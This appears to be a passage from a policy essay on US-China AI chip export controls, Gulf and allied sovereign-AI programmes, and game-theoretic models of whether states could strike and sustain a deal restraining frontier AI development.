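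By early December neither government had publicly offered to link access to restraint in AI development. Washington was reducing access. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies renting advanced American chips through data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the limits violated understandings between the two leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The ministry still extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. So the two governments bargain over chips, but China's leverage is its minerals, and it has not publicly offered to limit its AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

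### Beijing limits the chips that Washington allows

In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, so the policy was openly a bet that access would weaken China's own chip industry.

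Beijing did not cooperate. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

That December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule that followed in January 2026 required officials to review each application and an outside laboratory to test the chips, and it capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. The United States also put a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country on their way to China.

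By May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But in July Congress heard that H200 exports had been "minimal".

Beijing caused much of the gap. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

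Sales picked up after July. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. Sales were therefore no longer "minimal" by the autumn, but they were still small compared with what Washington had approved. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and didn't explain why.

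Chinese companies would evidently have bought more American chips. CNA reports that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules permit. If their government had allowed it, these companies might have replaced many Chinese chips with American ones. The government stopped them because it didn't want the country to depend on a supplier that Washington controls.

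China also kept investing in its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In September 2025, two months after the H20 returned to sale, Huawei announced new AI chips for each year through 2028. Bessent blamed the shortage of H200 orders on China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

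Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that export restrictions encourage companies such as Huawei to develop alternatives, according to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening*. The restrictions that began in 2022 probably helped Huawei by leaving Chinese customers with fewer choices. But China had created its first national chip fund in 2014, and it kept developing its own chips after the restrictions were relaxed in 2025.

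### Foreign chips made Chinese models better

Chinese developers can use foreign chips without importing them by renting data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that these rented centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times.

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, has used such data centres to train its own models. It normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The estimate comes from an unnamed person who knows the company's operations. If it's roughly right, access to American chips has sped up Chinese frontier AI. The new American rule requires a licence for arrangements larger than about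 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States bars exports of those chips to China.

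Access to finished models may have helped in the same way. Developers can use it for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic competes with these companies, but The Business Times also cites sources who say that safeguards against distillation have slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai. A leading state that offered a rival its models through an online service might therefore help the rival build its own.

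Access to foreign chips seems to have delayed the switch to Chinese chips at some companies. The consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot did not plan to approach Chinese chipmakers about training until its access abroad came under threat. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects China to fall further behind in the near term but become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time.

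### The Gulf gave up a supplier, not its models

The closest example of a payment for restraint in AI is a deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi company that had used Chinese equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 after close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and the two companies gave both governments binding security assurances. The United Arab Emirates gave up a Chinese supplier and gained better access to American technology, but nobody asked it to stop developing AI.

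Larger agreements followed. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Nvidia agreed to send a first order of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. In November the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to each of Humain and G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

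The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both kept building models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released a new version of its Falcon model in May 2024, a month after the Microsoft deal, and others in the following year. In September 2025 a state university in Abu Dhabi worked with G42 to release K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates were therefore still using Chinese model weights after removing Chinese hardware. Humain launched a chat service in August 2025 based on ALLaM, an Arabic model developed in Saudi Arabia.

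But the Emirati effort didn't grow much. A common estimate of a model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. The largest Falcon of 2023 had 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The largest Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, had 34 billion parameters and learned from about 18 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Both are less than a fifth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

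Easy access to American models may have given the institute less reason to train anything larger. The institute may also have lacked the chips or the staff, or decided that a small, efficient model would be more useful. The large chip deliveries came too late to affect these models, so Falcon's record is weak evidence of what the Emirates will do with the chips.

### Allies that could already use the best models

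Access alone has not replaced domestic effort even in Europe and South Korea, where companies can buy advanced Nvidia chips and use leading American models with few restrictions. Governments in both places have started programs for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That September, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The same month, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral.

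South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models, aiming for 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign ones. Two months later Nvidia promised the country more than 260,000 chips. In January 2026 the government dropped the internet company Naver from the program after finding that its model relied on a component from Qwen, which suggests that the government's main goal was a model built in Korea rather than just a good Korean chatbot.

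The United States has made no demand over AI comparable to the one that ended South Korea's nuclear weapons program. In July 2025 Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete American AI systems, so the aim is to win customers. South Korea can buy these systems and still build its own models.

### Why did they keep building?

Access may have been too limited or too easy to withdraw, an explanation that fits China well. Washington blocked the H20 and allowed it again within three months, and its policy on rented computing has since moved the other way. Trump suggested in November that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Congress may tighten the rules further. Senator Tom Cotton promised a series of export-control bills, according to Business Standard's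 *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026). A government that stopped developing its own chips in return for such access would be taking a large risk.

Fear of losing access might explain Europe's programs, though limited access can't. In May 2025 AP reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never cut off services to the court. European officials have cited the episode as a reason to reduce their dependence on American companies.

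States' spending suggests that there are limits to what they will give up for independence, so an offer of access might satisfy them. By the same estimate as before, Switzerland's Apertus took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, less than a third of the figure for GPT-4, which was three years older. Switzerland was paying for some expertise and a fallback rather than a frontier model. Even China, which has stronger reasons to avoid dependence, let its companies have some H200s for training because Chinese chips couldn't yet match them.

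Access may instead have slowed domestic effort without ending it. When OpenAI began blocking its programming interface in China in July 2024, Chinese developers offered free usage and help with switching to win over OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's service had therefore been taking some demand away from Chinese models. Moonshot's late interest in Chinese chips also suggests that foreign access slowed domestic effort.

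The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can observe how much France or the Emirates would have spent without American models. It would be easiest to see in a country that had good access and then lost it. China is now in roughly that position with rented chips, but safeguards against distillation are also slowing its developers, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

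## Would an AI deal meet the conditions under which nuclear deals hold?

No state is known to have traded away its frontier AI, but models of nuclear deals suggest what such a deal would need. Building the AI must leave the two states worse off in total. The state making concessions must also detect the work in time, be willing to punish it, and keep making concessions for as long as the other state holds back. Frontier AI makes each of these conditions harder to meet. The first is harder because an AI system, unlike a bomb, can earn money.

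### A weapon that can pay for itself

The illustration below adds two numbers to the running example. The leader is now the paying state, and its rival is the potential builder. Let b be what a finished system earns its owner in each period. Let L be the expected loss per period that the system imposes on both states together, for instance through an accident or because people lose control of it. The building cost k is still 1 and the discount factor d is still 0.9. Both states can gain from a deal only if

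k(1 − d) + dL ≥ db.

With these values, b can't exceed about 0.11 + L. If L is zero, the condition is met only if the system earns less than it costs to build. This is always true of a bomb but may not be true of frontier AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's GDP. They presumably expect to earn it back. If they are right, and a rival could do the same, money alone can't buy the rival's restraint.

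| Example | Least the rival will accept each period | Most the leader will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb, which earns nothing | 0.39 | 0.45 | Deal |
| An AI system that earns 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | No deal |
| The same system, with a joint loss of 0.1 shared equally | 0.44 | 0.50 | Deal |
| An AI system that earns 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.45 | No deal |
| The same system, if the leader also offers access worth 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.45 | Deal |

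In the second row, both states would still gain slightly from a deal, but the rival could take one payment and build anyway. When L is zero, b has to be below about 0.06 to prevent that.

When b is 0.2 and L is zero, no payment would make a deal acceptable to both states, because together they would get 1.08 per period if the rival built and only 1 if it didn't. Access can make a deal possible by giving the rival some of the benefits of AI without the expense of a second system. If the rival values access at 0.15 and the leader loses nothing by providing it, the total under a deal rises to 1.15, and the rival will agree not to build for a payment of 0.44.

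But this deal is fragile. It fails if providing access lowers the leader's payoff by 0.02 a period, or if the rival sees a one-in-ten chance each period that the leader will withhold access. The rival must also value access at about 70 percent of what its own system would earn. That may be realistic for a government that mainly wants AI in its factories and offices. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes China this way, as a country that treats AI as a means rather than an end and whose leading developers focus less on artificial general intelligence. Yet Beijing has also held back American chips that its companies wanted to buy, so it evidently values independence highly.

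Shared danger can also make a deal possible, because it makes the rival willing to accept less and the leader willing to offer more. If the joint loss, L, were above about 0.11, the leader in this example would rather attack than tolerate the rival's system, and could use a threat instead of concessions. But L includes only the danger that the rival's system adds. If the leader keeps building equally dangerous systems, the rival's restraint may not make either of them much safer.

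### What the leader could see

Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states probably have good visibility into one another's AI projects at present because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

Inspectors could also see a data centre without knowing what it computes, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers and to train a new model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed solution, a small processor attached to each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had or hadn't done. Inspectors would also test a sample of new chips for tampering. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. That might deter a state that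 needed a huge secret cluster, but a thief might need only one doctored chip to copy a finished model.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much more ambitious scheme, Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both could audit. The AI Futures Project gives a covert program less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. A reader replied that China might join and cheat anyway, because slowing America down would benefit China even if the secret program failed.

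Software improvements are harder to monitor than chips. One commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement asked how a deal could stay stable after someone found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments could then run it in secret. The nuclear equivalent would be a way to make bomb material in an ordinary workshop.

Secrecy inside companies can also make restraint harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each slow down or speed up at any time. In their model, the longer a firm's progress stays hidden before a product release, the bigger the lead it can build before the other firm can react. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

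### What the leader could do about cheating

Cutting off access is a credible punishment, but it would have little effect once the rival has a good system of its own. A leader that discovered cheating only after that point would need a harsher punishment.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This resembles the case in Spaniel's model in which a threat of attack makes payment unnecessary, except that here the weaker state can also threaten the stronger one. Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would remain stable unless states could easily see and disrupt each other's projects.

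Plan A relies on a similar threat, because each country could destroy the other's computing capacity if it accepted the loss of its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, argues that this arrangement is worse than nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also gain by triggering the destruction. The critic further objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling ordinary disputes, so the two presidents in its story bargain, threaten and shout. One of Plan A's creators replied that even this would be better than the present situation.

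That answer is fair, but the punishment is still out of proportion to most violations. Governments would hesitate to wreck their own economies over one suspicious training run, and a rival that knew this could cheat in small steps. Suspending access for a few months would be a more believable response to a small breach, if the rival still needed it.

### Who keeps the leader paying?

The other state keeps making concessions because a nuclear builder could restart its program. That ability may last for decades, since a bomb of an old design still deters an attack. An AI developer that stops work, however, falls behind. Its engineers leave, and a system that would have matched the leader's a few years ago may offer little protection against the leader's latest one.

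In the example where b is 0.2, once restarting and catching up would cost the rival more than 4.5, it wouldn't build even if the payments stopped, so it would have no claim to them. If that cost began at 1 and rose by 35 percent a year, it would reach 4.5 in about five years. A rival that foresaw this would have good reason to refuse the deal.

The leader's position could also improve suddenly. Suppose that each year there is some chance that its lead becomes decisive, meaning that nothing the rival does can threaten it any longer. It then stops paying and starts charging the full value of access, so the rival is left with 0.2. With access worth 0.15, a chance of just 1 percent a year is enough to prevent a deal. With access worth 0.2, a deal survives a 3 percent chance but not a 4 percent chance. (These figures assume that a rival with its own system would stay safe. If the leader could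 overpower it anyway, building would be less attractive and a deal somewhat easier.)

The same problem arises in Spaniel's case of a paying state that will soon recover its ability to attack, but an AI deal may itself cause the problem sooner. A rival's restraint gives the leader more time to pull ahead, and in an unrestricted race the leader might never have gained such a large lead.

A formal pledge wouldn't solve this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when they believe their survival is at stake. It argues that trust is more promising, because a state won't develop superintelligence if it believes its rival won't. But that belief would have to survive changes of government in both countries, and it doesn't reassure a rival that has stopped while the leader continues.

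Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee the leader might offer. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it would keep its technological advantage but promise not to build weapons that threatened others, such as missile defences good enough to cancel their nuclear deterrents. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it would give up some of the advantage by limiting its own AI or sharing it. A leader would much prefer to guarantee sovereignty. But by the time unforeseen weapons appeared, the rival might be too weak to object, so Aarne and Petrie think it may demand the stronger balance-of-power guarantee early, while it still has leverage.

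### A treaty with an 80 percent favourite

Aarne and Petrie also ask whether two states would join a treaty on AI and stay in it. Their game has four variables. U(C) is the value of cooperating, which they set at 1 for each side. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race, and P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both. P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it is the first to defect. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state stays in the treaty if

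U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the main example, where U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 percent, neither state should defect unless that would give it more than about a 74 percent chance of winning. If monitors notice cheating quickly, the first state to defect gains little, so its chance of winning stays closer to 50 percent.

A state that is ahead when it decides whether to join may have better odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie say that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. With the values in their main example, it wouldn't, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the treaty 1. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent.

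They suggest that the laggard could bring the leader into a deal by offering it concessions. In nuclear bargains, concessions usually go the other way. By the paper's numbers, racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, so it could give up 0.08 to match the leader's alternative and still be far better off than if it raced. One of Plan A's creators similarly says, in reply to the GreaterWrong critique, that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal.

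The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. No transfer can satisfy both sides if racing is worth more to the two states combined than the total of 2 they would share under the treaty. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, this happens when the value of winning, U(W), is above about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, so over most of that range the laggard couldn't offer enough.

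Aarne and Petrie also concede that a government would probably rather lose to another state than to a machine or in a nuclear war. If losing to another state were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 68 percent. Both governments have to believe in the danger, too. Aarne and Petrie support their 10 percent with a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Presidents may see the risk very differently from researchers.

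The game also leaves out the possibility that the leader will later be tempted to leave the treaty. If its chance of winning rose from 80 to 95 percent during the treaty, racing would be worth 1.28 to it, and the 0.08 that persuaded it to join would no longer be enough to keep it from leaving.

### What each side would hold at the end

A limit on AI might have an end date, and what the two sides expect to have by then affects whether they sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with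 four months' notice.

The notice period is based on the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. That would give the other parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one, but it offers much less protection against a party that already has the chips and only needs to use them differently. Four months would also be too short for China to catch up if Washington withdrew, since Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

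Research on better methods would continue under the cap, so both sides would end the five years with better software, and probably more chips, ready for a larger training run. If only the rival had accepted limits, the leader would have five more years of experience with frontier systems, while the rival might have little beyond its existing chips and whatever access the leader still allowed.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if Plan A collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one without any deal. The paper explains that under the plan, developers would have to publish new algorithms, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. A defector could then gain a large advantage almost at once by running the banned algorithms on the computing power that had accumulated.

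Fear of that outcome might help hold the agreement together. In Aarne and Petrie's game, if a breakdown carried a 30 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 10 percent, racing would be worth only 0.84 to the 80 percent favourite, so it would stay in the agreement. But if the agreement collapsed anyway, through a misunderstanding or a change of government, both countries would face the higher risk. A nuclear deal rarely has this drawback, because a state that resumes a frozen program usually starts from where it stopped.

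Finke assumes that no state can shut down another's chips, so the main consequence of breaking the agreement would be a damaged reputation. The Washington naval treaty is a discouraging precedent because, as Finke notes, several parties broke its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice to end it. Still, its limits held for years, and a pause of that length might be worthwhile if researchers used it to make AI safer.

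### Could hardware or joint ownership hold the leader to its promise?

Apart from online access, which the leader can end at any time, most of the technology for an AI deal is still only proposed. Some commercial chips contain security modules and protection against tampering, but Aarne and Petrie expect a determined government to defeat them, because manufacturers designed them in a hurry and for lower stakes. Open designs for secure chip components also exist, but no one has shown that rival governments would trust the complete device, and no international body exists to oversee its production.

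If such hardware worked, it could make access harder to withdraw. The leader could place a locked copy of a model on chips in the rival's own data centres, an arrangement Aarne and Petrie call controlled deployment. The rival could use the model privately but couldn't copy or alter it, and the leader couldn't recall it. This would protect the rival's hospitals and factories from a sudden cut-off, but it would not guarantee access to next year's model, which the rival would need if the leader kept advancing. The leader would also have less to take away if the rival cheated.

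Escrow would require the leader to deposit each new model with an independent party before using it. Chips could in principle block a model from running until its owner had shared it with certain other states. Aarne and Petrie consider such a rule technically difficult to enforce without a trusted third party. The United States and China would have trouble agreeing on one, and intelligence services would want to steal the models it held.

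Computing capacity might be easier to protect than models. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, and a signature from any one of several major states were enough, the leader could not shut down the rival's chips alone. But if the rival were one of those states, it could license its own chips, so the others could not shut them down as a penalty for breaking the deal.

Aarne and Petrie suggest going further with a mutual veto, which would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing or block training runs that push the frontier forward. They don't expect states to use it often. Its purpose would be to let a lagging state bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. It is the only one of these devices that directly stops the leader from reaching a point where it no longer has to offer concessions. But Washington would have to give Beijing the power to switch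 off America's most valuable industry. And if one side secretly found a way round the locks, it could keep its own chips running while the other side's remained subject to the veto.

Joint ownership is the easiest option technically but perhaps the hardest politically. If both countries built frontier AI in a single project, neither would have to wait for the other's payments. Finke thinks this would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could create an organisation more powerful than some of its members. Whichever country held the computers could also ignore the other.

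### Is shared fear enough?

Supporters of a deal argue that both countries could lose control of the same technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that unless the superpowers cooperate, AI itself may win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither argument depends on generosity or trust between governments.

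In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competing AI firms may hold back without being paid to, because each is protecting its own future profits. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the most capable system gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium when each firm responds only to the current state of the game. For example, suppose that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race, and that safety research moves half as fast as AI can. By the model's formula, both firms do better by keeping to the pace of safety research if racing carries a risk equivalent to at least 10 percent a year.

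The two sides might also have a great deal of wealth to divide. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in which the economy still grows extremely fast during the slowdown. If AI made everyone much richer, a leader could give its rival a large benefit and hardly notice the loss. This helps most if governments care mainly about keeping what they have, because a government that wants to be stronger than its rival will worry about its relative share however large the total becomes.

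*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about fear by comparing the payoff from deploying a powerful system first with the payoff from letting the rival do so. Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to the leader, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 100. The leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 50. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the leader can expect to lose 460 and the follower 500. Leading is still better by 40, because both sides suffer the same disaster whoever causes it.

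Fear can even speed up the race. Two governments could fully agree about the danger, yet each believe that its own AI would be safer than the other's. Each would then have a further reason to go first, and the worse the potential disaster, the stronger that reason would be.

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying if the leader doesn't. That is a reasonable description of a race near its end, but it leaves out the agreement that supporters of a deal have in mind, in which neither deploys. Tan acknowledges this difference when discussing work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike Tan's, a leader can also reduce the danger by pausing while its rival is still behind. The two models suggest that a deal would be easier while both sides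 can still risk waiting.

Tan also finds that sharing the prize can remove the pressure to race. In the example where a disaster causes a loss of 100, the formulas imply that the follower would have to receive about 45 percent of the winner's gains. But the winner would hand over this share after winning, when the follower would be least able to enforce the agreement.

Politics may prevent a deal even if both sides understand the danger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to China. The GreaterWrong critic adds that China, which leads in batteries, robots and much other manufacturing, may not believe that an American lead of some months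 in AI threatens it.

The opponents have the stronger argument about a rival giving up frontier AI altogether. The rival would have to give up a valuable industry in return for promises that the leader could break more easily each year. So far, neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as if it thought the shared danger outweighed this. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital.

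A narrower bargain has better prospects. Suppose frontier AI as a whole would earn the rival 0.2 a period and add a joint danger of 0.08, but one risky kind of training accounts for 0.05 of the earnings and 0.06 of the danger. Banning the whole industry would leave the two states worse off together, while banning only the risky training would leave them better off. If both states accepted the narrower ban, neither would fall behind by complying, and the deal would not depend on the leader continuing to make yearly payments.
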